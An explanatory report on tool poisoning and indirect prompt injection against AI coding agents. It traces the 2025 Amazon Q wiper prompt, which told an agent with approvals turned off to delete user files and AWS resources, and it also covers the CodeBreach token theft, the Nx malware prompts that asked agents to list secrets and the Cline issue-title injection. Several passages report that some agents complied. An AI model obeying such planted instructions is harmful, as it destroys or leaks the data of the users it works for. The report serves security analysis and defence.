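# Tool poisoning attacks on AI agents and the 2025 Amazon Q incident

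## What is tool poisoning, and why do agents act on text they read?

Tool poisoning is an attack on AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer. An attacker plants instructions in text that an agent will read while it works. The agent follows them and uses its own tools to leak, alter or destroy something that belongs to its user. Often the attacker can do this just by getting a few sentences into text the model reads, without a password or a flaw in the user's software. Security researchers named the attack in April 2025, and that July a destructive prompt shipped inside Amazon's Q coding assistant.

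### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and produces more text. By itself it cannot open a file or send an email. An agent is a language model that an ordinary program, called the host, runs in a loop. The host, which might be a code editor or a command-line assistant, carries out the actions the model writes. It also builds the context, which is all the text the model reads before it produces its next output. The context includes a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a set of parameters. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text containing the tool's name and values for its parameters. The host runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again.

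*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding assistant. On each pass, the model produces either a tool call, which continues the loop, or a final message to the user, which ends it. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Codex keeps no state on the model's side, so the host resends the accumulated text on each pass, with the old context unchanged at the start. A planted sentence that enters on the second pass is therefore still there on the twentieth, unless the host has condensed the history to save space.

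### One harmless request

Suppose a user asks Codex to add an architecture.md file that explains how the parts of a project fit together. The table lists what goes into the context, in order, according to Bolin.

| Step | Text that enters the context | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| The host prepares the session | A general system message | The company that serves the model |
| | Definitions of the available tools | The makers of the host, the model company and outside developers whose tools the user has added |
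| | Basic instructions for the model | The makers of the host, unless the user's settings replace them |
| | A note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission | The makers of the host |
| | Further instructions from settings and project files | The user, or whoever contributed to the project |
| | A note of the current folder and command shell | The host, automatically |
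| The user types | The request for architecture.md | The user |
| The model responds | A tool call to read the project's README file | The model |
| The host runs the call | The contents of the README | Everyone who ever edited that file |
| The model responds | A tool call that writes architecture.md | The model |
| The host runs the call | A confirmation or an error message | The tool |
| The model responds | A message that the file is ready | The model |

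The user wrote one line of this text, or a little more if they also wrote the settings. This is harmless when the other writers want the job done too, or never thought about agents at all. But if the README contained a stranger's paragraph addressed to coding agents, the loop would run the same way and the host would append that paragraph like any other text.

InfoQ (2026), summarising the same loop, lists the project file AGENTS.md among the inputs. A project's developers use this file to leave standing instructions for coding agents. Every item in a Codex context has a role that determines how much weight it should have. System items rank highest, followed by developer, user and assistant items. According to Bolin, Codex gathers its "user instructions" from several sources and gives them the user role, which is also the role of the request the user has just typed.

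### How outside tools reach the context

Most hosts come with a few built-in tools. They get others by connecting to outside programs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. These programs are called MCP servers, and they can run on the user's own machine or somewhere on the internet. The project's blog put downloads of its main software kits at close to half a billion a month in July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

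According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a page of the current specification, the host starts a connection by creating a separate client for each server, and each client communicates only with its own server. The client and server used to begin with a handshake, but the 28 July 2026 version of the specification removed it, and each request now includes all the client information the server needs.

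The client then requests the server's list of tools. In the example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the server returns a tool called get_weather with a one-line description and one parameter, a location, which has its own short explanation. The host loads this text into the context. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a test suite for attacks on MCP tools, places this step before the user's query, so the model already has the description when the user asks about the weather. The model then writes a call with "New York" as the location, the client passes it to the server, and the server returns a few words on temperature and cloud, which also go into the context. The server's developer thus supplies text twice, in the description and in the result.

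Under the specification, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. This protects the conversation from the servers, but it protects the model much less, because the host combines text from all the servers into a single context. For example, a tool description from a recently installed server for adding numbers appears in the same context as the tools for the user's email.

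The specification also calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them by itself based on its context. It recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a call. The protocol leaves the design of the interface to each host.

### Why the model has no firm line between instructions and data

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. People who build websites tend to compare it to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C says he thinks the comparison is dangerous. Programmers can properly fix SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input separately, so the database engine cannot run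 the input as a command, whatever it contains.

A language model has no built-in way to separate instructions from the other text it reads. It predicts the next token, a word or a piece of one, from all the text so far. David C gives the example of a system that scores job applications, where a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve it. The recruiter's instruction and the candidate's line are both text that affects the model's prediction. *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes a change to the architecture, traces the problem to the model's first step, where an ordinary model converts words into numbers in the same way whether they belong to a command or a document.

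*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) reports experiments on nine models, which are now old. None had a dedicated mechanism for telling instructions apart from data. Rewording the prompt, optimising it automatically and training the models further all failed to produce a model that separated the two reliably and stayed useful.

Developers tag each stretch of the context with its role and train models to obey the user and treat tool output as information, which helps. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) asked agents to summarise a web page that contained a hidden, fake user command to upload a file of secrets. Five of the six models obeyed the command in at most 2% of trials, and the sixth in 26%.

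Ye and colleagues argue that models have learned what common attacks look like, not how to tell who is speaking. They built probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and trained them on identical passages wrapped in different role tags, so that the tag was the only thing a probe could learn to detect. They then re-wrapped the users' lines from 200 real conversations as tool output. If the models relied only on the tags to identify the speaker, the probes should have classified these lines as tool text. In all four models, the probes still classified them as user text, with an average probability of 76 to 88%, and the probability for tool text never went above 20%.

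In a further test, Ye and colleagues kept one planted command fixed and varied the words around it over 1,000 attempts. The agent obeyed 2% of the time when the probes rated the command least like user text, and 70% of the time when they rated it most like user text. An attacker can choose the wording of a passage but not its tag, and the wording seems to have more influence on whether the agent obeys. However, the probes covered only four models, of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and it is still unknown whether the largest commercial models represent roles in the same way.

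Even with better tags, an agent would still be supposed to act on some of the text that outsiders write. The Model Context Protocol specification advises a developer whose tool creates shopping baskets to state in the tool's description how long a basket lasts, so that the model can take this into account. It also calls for error messages to contain feedback that the model can use to correct itself and try again. Project instruction files exist solely to direct agents. A model that ignored every instruction outside the user's message would be safe from planted text but would be a poor agent. It has to judge whether an instruction serves the user's task, and an attacker can write one that appears to.

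### What an agent has that a chatbot lacks

A chatbot without tools can only advise. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, describes the user as the model's hands, opening the calendar and sending the email as the model suggests each step. If planted text misleads the chatbot, the user gets a bad answer but has a chance to notice the error before acting on it. An agent can use tools itself, so it may act on the planted text before the user notices anything wrong.

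An agent acts with the user's authority. A coding agent typically runs in the user's account, with access to the user's files. It may also hold access tokens, secret strings that let a program act on an account, for example to write to a code repository. In computer security, a program with privileges is called a "confused deputy" when someone with fewer privileges tricks it into using them on his behalf. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because he doubts that anyone can fix the underlying flaw. He advises designers to assume the worst case, in which an attacker can directly use every tool the agent can call.

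How bad that case is depends on the combination of tools. In March 2026 the protocol's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), discussed programmer Simon Willison's rule of thumb, the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can read a stranger's text, follow its instructions to fetch a secret, and send the secret to the stranger. A tool that searches email is neither safe nor dangerous on its own, and users routinely mix tools from several servers, so the blog treats risk as a property of the whole session. The host's protections may not cover tools from MCP servers. Codex's sandbox, which restricts the files and networks a program can reach, covers only its built-in shell tool, and Bolin notes that tools from MCP servers must enforce their own limits.

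### From prompt injection to tool poisoning

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. At first people mostly pictured a user typing the hostile text, often into their own chatbot, to get round its restrictions. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) examined attacks in which the text comes from somebody else, and called them indirect prompt injection. The attacker doesn't interact with the model directly, but plants instructions in material that an application is likely to fetch. The paper's demonstrations worked against Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion engines and test applications built on GPT-4. In one, text hidden from human visitors to a web page changed the behaviour of the Bing assistant in the browser's sidebar.

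That paper already described much of what came later. Greshake and colleagues wrote that attackers could deliver the instructions through public web pages, emails, imported code, or text that a user copies and pastes. They compared processing fetched text to running arbitrary code, and expected autonomous systems to make the danger worse. NIST, the US standards agency, now uses the term "agent hijacking" for indirect prompt injection that causes an agent to take harmful actions.

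Invariant Labs, an agent security company, introduced the term "tool poisoning" in its *MCP Security Notification* (2025). It used the term for malicious instructions in the description of an MCP tool, which the model reads and the user normally does not. It described this as a specialised form of indirect prompt injection and supported its account with experiments on the code editor Cursor. Research papers have mostly kept this meaning. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) state explicitly in *MCP-ITP* that the instructions can also be in the specification of a tool's parameters. Wang and colleagues emphasise that a poisoned description takes effect before any tool has run, whereas a poisoned result takes effect only after a tool is called.

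Here the term covers the wider family as well, meaning any planted text that steers an agent into unsafe tool actions. Invariant Labs' original attack goes by the narrower name of tool description poisoning. The wider use makes sense because the model meets all of this text in the same context, and the damage comes through the same tools. What differs is who can plant the text, and where:

- In the tool description, the operator of an MCP server can add orders to the explanation that the model reads before it makes any call.
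- In the material an agent reads while it works, such as a web page, an email, a source file or the result of a tool call, anyone able to write there can leave a passage for the agent to find.
- Through project settings and instruction files, a contributor to a shared project can place text in the context before the user has typed a word.
- With a prompt shipped inside the software, as in the Amazon Q case, an attacker who can alter the code of a host or one of its extensions reaches users through an update they have every reason to trust.

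## What happened to Amazon Q in July 2025?

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Programmers use it through an extension for Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, or through a separate command-line agent. In July 2025 an intruder altered the extension's source code, adding a prompt that instructed the command-line agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. AWS unknowingly shipped the prompt on 17 July, in version 1.84.0 of the extension, and replaced that version about a day and a half later. 404 Media made the incident public on 23 July in *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. According to AWS, an error in the attacker's code kept the prompt from doing anything. The press reports mention no victims.

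Most public knowledge of the case comes from AWS's security bulletins and from Michael Bargury, co-founder of the agent security company Zenity. Bargury reconstructed the timeline from GitHub, where AWS keeps the extension's code, and from GH Archive, a public log of GitHub activity that still lists deleted posts and tags. His account appears in Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection*.

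### How the attacker got write access

Anyone with a GitHub account can propose a change to an open-source project's code by sending a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. On 25 July, AWS said that someone had used a pull request to steal an access token, and had then used the token to write to the repository. Early accounts had assumed that AWS merged a bad pull request. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted Corey Quinn, a commentator on AWS, saying so, and the security company Koi wondered how the change could have passed AWS's review.

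The theft exploited AWS CodeBuild, a service that compiles, tests and packages source code. Development teams often have CodeBuild process every pull request so they know whether a change breaks anything before they read it. But building a change usually means running code that comes with it, so a stranger's code can run in the build environment before anyone has reviewed it. The environment also holds an access token for the project's GitHub repository, which CodeBuild needs to fetch the code and set up automatic builds. AWS (2025) explained in bulletin AWS-2025-016 that code in a pull request could take a memory dump, a copy of the build environment's working memory, and extract the token from it.

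The token for the Q extension could change the code as well as read it. A read-only token would have been of little use to a thief, since the code is public. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), or bulletin AWS-2025-015, describes the token as "inappropriately scoped". The attacker had gained access to the repositories for the extension and for the AWS SDK for .NET, a library that programmers use to connect their software to AWS. AWS told users of the library that they did not need to do anything.

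Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had reported the CodeBuild weakness to AWS, which discovered the theft while investigating. The Stack described how such an attack can hide from human reviewers. The attacker opens a harmless-looking pull request, adds malicious code, waits for the automatic build to run, and then rewrites the branch's history to remove that code. A maintainer who opens the pull request later sees only the harmless part.

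The date of the theft is still unclear. The attacker told 404 Media that they had sent the pull request in late June and received "admin credentials on a silver platter", but no other source supports that date. Bargury searched GH Archive for any June activity in the extension's repository by lkmanka58, the account that later planted the prompt, and found none. This is weak evidence against the attacker's story, because the search covered one username in one repository and the attacker claimed to have used a random account. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025) dates the pull request to 13 July, the day the prompt was planted. AWS has confirmed the method, but its bulletins give no date for the theft.

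### From commit to release

The table follows Bargury's timeline, except for the last row, which comes from AWS. A commit is a saved change to the code, and a tag is a label for a particular state of the code.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July, 07:52 | lkmanka58 posts a complaint in the extension's repository, calling Amazon Q deceptive |
| 13 July, 19:26 | A second account commits what looks like a harmless backup of the extension's start-up file |
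| 13 July, 19:41 | An AWS automation account creates a tag named "stability" |
| 13 July, 20:10 | lkmanka58 commits the destructive prompt to the backup file |
| 13 July, 20:30 | lkmanka58 commits a downloader to the script that packages the extension |
| 17 July, 20:29 | AWS releases version 1.84.0 |
| 18 July, 23:21 | A pull request with three reviewers removes the downloader |
| 19 July, 03:58 | AWS releases version 1.85.0 |
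| 23 July, 14:02 | 404 Media publishes its story |
| 24 July, 01:00 | AWS publishes its first bulletin (the evening of 23 July in Seattle) |

The attacker put the prompt in the backup file under the "stability" tag, outside the main branch from which AWS makes its releases. Only the downloader went into the main branch, as part of a 67-line change to the packaging script. When that script ran, the downloader fetched the attacker's file from the tag and replaced the real start-up file with it, but only for the Q extension and only in a production build, the kind that goes out to users. A developer who built the extension for testing would have got the clean file and noticed nothing. Koi wrote that the file came from a repository the attacker controlled, but the code Koi reproduced points to AWS's own repository, which matches Bargury's account.

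The downloader's commit message, which described a fix to code suggestions, was identical to the message on a genuine change by the second account, although the two commits touched different files. Bargury could not establish whether the second account belonged to an innocent developer whose work the attacker was using as cover. He also could not determine who had prompted the automation account to create the tag.

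Bargury told The Stack that he considered the attacker sophisticated, despite the vulgar complaints they posted on GitHub. The attacker had studied AWS's build scripts, separated the downloader from the prompt and waited for a Sunday. AWS released the compromised version, which Fortune (2025) later reported had passed Amazon's verification.

Published accounts disagree about how long 1.84.0 was available. Toulas (2025), in *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands*, wrote that AWS heard from security researchers on 23 July and released the clean version, 1.85.0, the next day. Bargury's timestamps put the release on 19 July, and his date is much better supported. The public code history shows that the downloader was removed on 18 July, and AWS described 1.85.0 as already out in its bulletin on the evening of 23 July, Pacific time. Toulas may have mistaken the announcement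 date for the release date. By Bargury's timestamps, 1.84.0 was the newest version for about 31 and a half hours, which Quinn and Fortune round to two days. Koi's figure of five days counts from the commits of 13 July, four days before any user could have downloaded 1.84.0.

### What the prompt told the agent to do

When a user with version 1.84.0 opened VS Code, the extension's start-up file ran, including the attacker's addition. JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) describes a new function in the extension that called Amazon's Q command-line tool with a malicious prompt. The extension tried to start a separate agent to do the deleting instead of deleting anything itself.

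The call included one option that approved all of the agent's tools in advance and another that made the agent run without user interaction. Ordinarily, the host can show an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow an action before the host carries it out. With these options on, the host would have executed each tool call as the model wrote it, without giving the user a chance to refuse.

The prompt was a paragraph of plain English. It told the model that it was an agent with access to files and a command shell, and that its goal was to "clean a system to a near-factory state". The agent was to start with the user's home folder, leave hidden folders alone, and continue until it had finished, logging its deletions in a temporary folder. It was then to look for AWS profiles (saved settings for logging in to AWS accounts) on the machine and use them to shut down virtual servers, delete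 stored data and remove user accounts. The agent was to consult AWS's documentation for anything the attacker had not spelled out, and deal with errors as they came up.

The attacker did not need to know which files or cloud accounts a victim had, because the agent was supposed to find them. But the plan depended on conditions the attacker could not control. The user had to have installed the command-line tool as well as the extension, and the model had to comply with a request to destroy its user's work. The cloud deletions also required a saved profile with enough permissions. People disagree about whether this was an AI attack or an ordinary supply-chain attack with an unusual payload.

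### Why the attack failed

AWS has given slightly different explanations for the failure. In its first bulletin, it said the modification would not have worked because of improper formatting, as AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) recorded before AWS revised the text. In the current bulletin, AWS attributes the failure to a syntax error (a mistake in the form of the code) and describes the malicious code as "unsuccessful in executing".

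NIST's *CVE-2025-8217 Detail* (2025) gives the most exact description, which Amazon supplied. CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue of software flaws. According to the description, the injected code runs when the extension starts, but a syntax error prevents it from successfully calling the Q command-line tool.

In this version, the attacker's code ran but its call to the agent failed, which can reconcile two accounts that seem to conflict. Toulas mentioned reports that the code had executed harmlessly, and The Stack wrote that people could see the faulty prompt executing on customers' machines. If this version is right, the mistake was more likely in the command that the start-up file tried to run than in the file itself, because a syntax error in the file would probably have stopped the whole extension from loading.

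Nobody seems to have published an analysis identifying the error. Bargury and Koi both reproduced the call without pointing to a fault in it. The security company Wiz later attributed the failure to a typo but did not say what the typo was.

The attacker said the prompt was "designed to be defective". In statements to 404 Media, which SC Media repeated, they said they wanted to expose Amazon's AI "security theater" and see whether the company would publicly admit to poor security. This is compatible with AWS's finding, since the attacker could have made the syntax error on purpose, which The Stack thought likely. The attacker's statement appeared on the morning of 23 July, and AWS did not mention bad formatting until that evening, which gives the claim a little support. But 1.84.0 had been out for almost six days by then, long enough for anyone to notice that no one was complaining of lost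 files. The downloader was written carefully, so an accidental error in the final call would be somewhat surprising, but careful programmers also make typos, and the attacker's intention remains unproven.

Koi disagreed with AWS and wrote of the attack, "It worked." Its evidence is that AWS distributed a version containing the instructions, which AWS does not deny. Koi accepts that there was no mass destruction and says that nobody knows whether any user experienced the destructive behaviour. It also quotes Amazon as saying that the extension was "non-functional during this period", and reasonably asks why AWS would distribute an extension that didn't function. Neither AWS bulletin now contains that phrase. In them, AWS claims only that the malicious code failed, not that the whole extension did.

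AWS also said that it had "confirmed that no customer resources were impacted". Quinn doubted that it could know this. He pointed out in Last Week in AWS that the prompt told the agent to record its deletions on the victim's own computer, where AWS could not read them. To check directly, AWS would have had to search the temporary folders of every machine that ran version 1.84.0. Quinn is right that AWS could not read these records, but AWS based its conclusion on inspecting the code. If the error breaks the call in the same way everywhere, AWS can know that the attack failed without examining customers' machines. However, AWS has not described the error, so readers of the bulletin cannot verify this conclusion from it.

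Amazon rated the flaw 5.1 out of 10, which is medium severity. That score applies to the inert code that AWS shipped, and a version with a working call would presumably have scored much higher.

Some coverage also overstated the number of people at risk. SC Media cited more than 964,000 installs, a figure from the extension's page in Microsoft's marketplace, and Toulas wrote of nearly one million. This is the total for all versions since the extension first appeared there. OECD's *Hacker Injects Destructive Commands into Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant* (2025), a machine-written entry in an incident database, presents this total as "nearly a million users" exposed to harm. AWS's bulletins do not state how many people received 1.84.0. The number could be large, because VS Code updates extensions automatically for many users, but a version that was current for 31 hours cannot have reached everyone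 who had ever installed the extension.

### AWS's response and its critics

AWS revoked and replaced the stolen credentials, removed the malicious code, withdrew version 1.84.0 from distribution and released version 1.85.0. Existing copies of 1.84.0 still contained the prompt, so the bulletin tells customers to stop using them and to update any modified versions of the extension they had built from the same code.

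AWS added protections against memory dumps in one common type of CodeBuild build. It acknowledged that these protections were limited because builds run contributors' code, which can access anything the build environment can. AWS therefore strongly recommended that customers not automatically build pull requests from untrusted contributors. It said customers who had been doing so with a token that could write to their repository should replace the token and check their logs for signs of misuse. Matt Moore of the software security company Chainguard told The Stack that short-lived credentials, or rules requiring signed commits and protecting the main branch, might have prevented the attack.

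The criticism was mostly about disclosure. AWS released a clean version on 19 July but did not warn customers until the evening of 23 July, almost five days later and about eleven hours after 404 Media's story. Kevin McLaughlin noted in The Information's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* that a public advisory is standard practice in the software industry, and that an earlier one would have let customers check their computers for problems immediately. AWS spokespeople had not explained the delay on the record. A former AWS manager told him that the silence was arguably a bigger misstep than the malicious code.

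AWS's first warning was mild. According to SC Media, AWS wrote that someone had "attempted" a potentially unapproved modification, and a spokesperson said that customers could install version 1.85 "as an added precaution". Two days later, AWS revised the bulletin to say that it had distributed malicious code. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025) shows that the CVE number was reserved the same day, 25 July. Many companies find vulnerable software by searching for CVE numbers, so their usual scans could not have detected the problem before then.

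Meanwhile, The Stack reported that AWS appeared to be deleting pull requests and other traces of the attacker from GitHub. Bargury found that the 13 July complaint and the "stability" tag were gone, and he knew of them only through GH Archive. Koi reported that the commit with the downloader was still visible but that AWS had removed the pull request behind it, along with any discussion among reviewers. If the attacker committed the downloader directly with the stolen token, as AWS's account implies, there may have been no such discussion. The pull request that stole the token would be more informative, but Bargury said he had not seen it.

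Removing that kind of material makes it harder for others to copy a working attack on CodeBuild, but AWS's bulletins do not give this reason or mention the deletions. Bargury asked AWS, through The Stack, when the attacker had obtained the token, what permissions it carried, which repositories had been vulnerable and for how long, what else AWS had asked GitHub to delete, and how AWS had found the theft. With an answer to the last question, other CodeBuild customers could have run the same searches on their own logs. AWS's bulletins partly answer the questions about permissions and repositories by naming two affected repositories and stating that the token could write to them. Bargury believed that the weakness extended well beyond those two, and that AWS had perhaps found no sign of intrusion elsewhere.

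### The weakness that Wiz found a month later

The Amazon Q incident prompted researchers at Wiz to look at how other projects used CodeBuild. In August 2025 they took control of a much more important AWS repository in a similar way, and they published the details in January 2026 as *CodeBreach*.

They began with AWS projects whose CodeBuild settings were publicly visible. Four of these built pull requests automatically, but each had a filter meant to limit builds to pull requests from trusted maintainers. In its July bulletin, AWS had recommended this kind of filter to customers as one safeguard.

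The filter contained the maintainers' numeric GitHub IDs. CodeBuild treated the list as a search pattern, and the pattern lacked the two characters that would have required an exact match, so any ID that contained a maintainer's ID would pass. For example, if the trusted ID were 123456, a newcomer with the ID 227123456 would also pass.

GitHub assigns IDs in sequence, and new ones now have nine digits. Any given six-digit ending comes up once in every million IDs. Wiz estimated that GitHub creates about 200,000 IDs a day, so a suitable one becomes available roughly every five days. To claim it before somebody else did, the researchers tracked the sequence until it was about 100 short of the number they wanted, then registered 200 automated accounts at once, one of which got the ID.

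The researchers used that account to send a pull request to the AWS SDK for JavaScript repository. It fixed a real bug but also added a package that searched the build environment's memory for the GitHub token. AWS had added protection against memory dumps after the Amazon Q attack, but it did not cover one of the processes that held the token. The token belonged to an automation account with full administrative rights, and the researchers used it to make themselves administrators of the repository. They could then have changed the code shortly before one of the SDK's weekly releases.

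The damage could have been much wider than in the Amazon Q case. Wiz, which sells cloud security products, says that 66% of cloud environments include the JavaScript SDK. AWS also uses it in the AWS Console, the website where customers manage their accounts. The researchers stopped at this point and reported the problem on 25 August. AWS corrected the filters and revoked the token within two days, and extended its memory protections in September.

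AWS replied publicly in *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026). It confirmed that the filters in four repositories had been faulty, but described these as mistakes in the individual projects and "not an issue in the CodeBuild service itself". AWS said it had checked its logs and found that nobody else had exploited the flaw. It also said that no inappropriate code had entered any of the repositories, and that it had since audited all its other open-source repositories for the same mistake.

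AWS's distinction holds for the filters, which its own project teams had written, but it fits the rest of the attack less well. CodeBuild puts the GitHub token in the build environment's memory by default, and the gap in the memory protection was also in CodeBuild. Wiz's researchers warn that the improved protection is still incomplete, because an attacker who gains higher privileges on the build machine could reach the token in memory. They recommend preventing untrusted pull requests from starting such builds. CodeBuild now has a setting for this, which holds a build until a maintainer approves it in a comment.

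## What does a prompt add when the attacker can already change the software?

The Amazon Q attacker could put their own code on every machine that installed version 1.84.0. Code editor extensions run with the user's full permissions, as the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) notes in *Clinejection*, and they can often reach credentials and source code. A few lines of ordinary JavaScript could therefore have deleted the home folder without a model, even on machines that lacked the Q command-line tool, where the prompt could do nothing. On this view, the model was incidental to a supply-chain attack, which reaches users through software they already trust. The attacker told 404 Media that they could have done much more damage with their access. Wiz also treats the case as a supply-chain attack, one of several that began with a small mistake in an automated build.

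### What the attacker gains and loses

A script can handle only the cases its author foresaw, so a script that deletes a stranger's cloud resources needs code for each service and each way of storing credentials. With the Amazon Q prompt, the attacker left the agent to work out those details.

A prompt may also be harder to detect. Many malware scanners look for code that resembles known malware, and a paragraph of English about cleaning up a computer contains little such code. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, Wiz's analysis of a later attack, lists flexibility and a chance of escaping detection as the two advantages of using a prompt.

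A prompt may let an attacker use services the agent is already signed in to, such as a company's email or issue tracker, which a malicious script might not be able to use. This is a weaker reason to use a prompt in the Amazon Q case, because the Q extension and the Q command-line tool both ran in the user's account, so the extension could have used the same AWS profiles directly.

In return, the attacker gives up reliability. Wiz points out that an attack through a model has more preconditions and can fail at more points. MITRE, a US research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems, similarly notes in an entry copied by the website PromptRiskDB that an attacker who launches an agent loses some control over what happens. The model may refuse, or it may search the wrong folder and report that it has finished.

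### The Nx packages of August 2025

About six weeks after the Amazon Q release, another attacker combined ordinary code and prompts in one piece of malware. The attacker targeted Nx, a tool for building JavaScript projects. *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025) reports that Nx had 4.6 million weekly downloads from npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. On 26 August 2025, the attacker began uploading malicious versions of Nx packages with a stolen publishing token.

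No model was involved in the break-in. A secondary account, *Nx Build "s1ngularity" Supply Chain Attack*, traces it to an automated GitHub job that let text from a pull request run as a shell command. Kurmi (2025) reported in *s1ngularity* that the attacker published 19 malicious versions in about two hours, and that they stayed online for just over five hours. According to Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, the Nx team discovered that its own VS Code extension had been installing the malicious versions automatically.

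The malware's ordinary code collected GitHub and npm tokens and environment variables (settings that often include passwords). The malware also looked for three command-line assistants, Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. It ran any it found with approvals turned off and asked for a list of potentially sensitive files. For Amazon Q, it used the same two options as the July attacker. It then uploaded the results to a new public repository in the victim's own GitHub account.

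Wiz counted more than 1,700 users whose secrets were exposed this way. The number of affected machines is unknown, because the malware may also have run on computers where it could not upload anything. The attacker later used stolen GitHub tokens to make public over 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts.

Wiz had data on more than a thousand victims and could see where the AI step failed:

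- About half of the victims had none of the three assistants. Some of the others had one that could not run, for example because the account was out of credit.
- Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests it received. Amazon Q, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly, and Gemini refused less often.
- Gemini's default limits on which folders it could reach stopped almost a quarter of its runs.
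- In many other runs, the assistant searched only the folder that contained Nx and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

The AI step extracted data in under a quarter of cases. The figure seems to cover all victims in the sample, including those with no assistant, since Wiz also says that 225 users lost files. The success rate was presumably higher among people who had a working assistant.

The files also contained few valid secrets. Wiz found fewer than 100 unique ones in 20,000 of the files, whereas the first phase of the attack leaked more than 2,000 secrets in total. The two counts may not cover the same victims, but ordinary code clearly stole most of the secrets. Wiz saw no successful theft of cryptocurrency, which the first version of the prompt had specifically targeted.

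The attacker kept rewriting the prompt during those two hours. In *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, McCarty (2025) identified four versions and ran each on a Mac using Claude and Gemini with approvals turned off.

| What the prompt asked for | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency wallets and credentials | Refused every time | Worked every time, listing 37,810 files in the first run |
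| Text files, for an "authorized" security test | Listed 181,071 files | Listed nothing in one run and about 408,000 files in the next |
| Text and configuration files, with no reason given | Worked in 2 of 10 runs | Failed every time |
| Configuration files on a Linux machine | Listed 89 files | Found nothing at first, then created the requested list in 2 of 5 runs |

These were only a few runs on one computer, but they show how erratic the results were. The longest lists must have consisted mostly of harmless text files. McCarty thinks the attacker had not tested the prompts beforehand and was experimenting on the victims.

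Wiz says the second version's mention of penetration testing (an authorised attempt to break into a system) led to refusals, but in McCarty's test Claude refused the first version and complied with the second. Wiz's evidence deserves more weight because it comes from real victims, although Wiz gives no refusal rate for each version. All of these results come from the models of August 2025.

McCarty's tests support both sides of the argument about what a prompt adds. The first prompt listed the folders to search and the file names to look for, so a short script could have done the job. Gemini did it by writing a standard search command. Its first attempt failed because it used options that macOS lacks, but Gemini rewrote the command and completed the search. A script written only for Linux would have stopped at the error.

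The Nx case is a poor test of whether prompts escape detection. Gooding and colleagues say that their company Socket's scanner quickly flagged the packages. But the packages also contained conventional code for stealing tokens, so it is unclear whether the scanner would have flagged a package whose only malicious content was a prompt.

### The Cline compromise of February 2026

In the Amazon Q and Nx cases, the attacker gained control of the software before using a prompt. With Cline, an open-source coding agent, the prompt probably came first.

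On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added an automated job that had Claude read and respond to each new issue, a bug report or question posted on GitHub. The job pasted the issue's title into Claude's prompt and let Claude run shell commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue. Khan tested this on a copy of the repository, using a title that imitated an error message and contained an instruction to install a helper package. Claude installed it in every attempt. npm runs a package's installation script, so the attacker's code would run without Claude reading it.

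The job could read Cline's code but not change it. However, it used the same cache as the job that published Cline's nightly test releases. A cache is a store of files that automated jobs reuse. An attacker could fill it with more than 10 GB of junk, making GitHub discard the genuine entries, and then put altered files in their place. The next nightly job would load those files and run the attacker's code, which would have access to Cline's publishing tokens. Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), describes the same route.

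Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January and followed up three times without getting a real answer. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the job within 30 minutes.

By then, somebody else had tried the attack. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), Michael Bargury, who had reconstructed the Amazon Q timeline, describes how he searched GH Archive again and recovered a deleted issue from 28 January whose title closely followed Khan's test wording. Khan's test copy had been public, and Bargury thinks the account that opened the issue found the method there. A few days later, Cline's nightly release job began to fail, and Khan recognised the way it failed as a trace of his own published cache-poisoning tool.

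When Cline replaced its publishing tokens after the disclosure, it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The npm page it used to check showed no active tokens. On 10 February an anonymous person emailed Khan to say they held working Cline credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked everything.

On 17 February someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only change apart from the version number was a script that installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. OpenClaw is legitimate software, and Cline says the attacker took no user data. The version was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports an estimate of 4,000 downloads, but the number of machines may differ.

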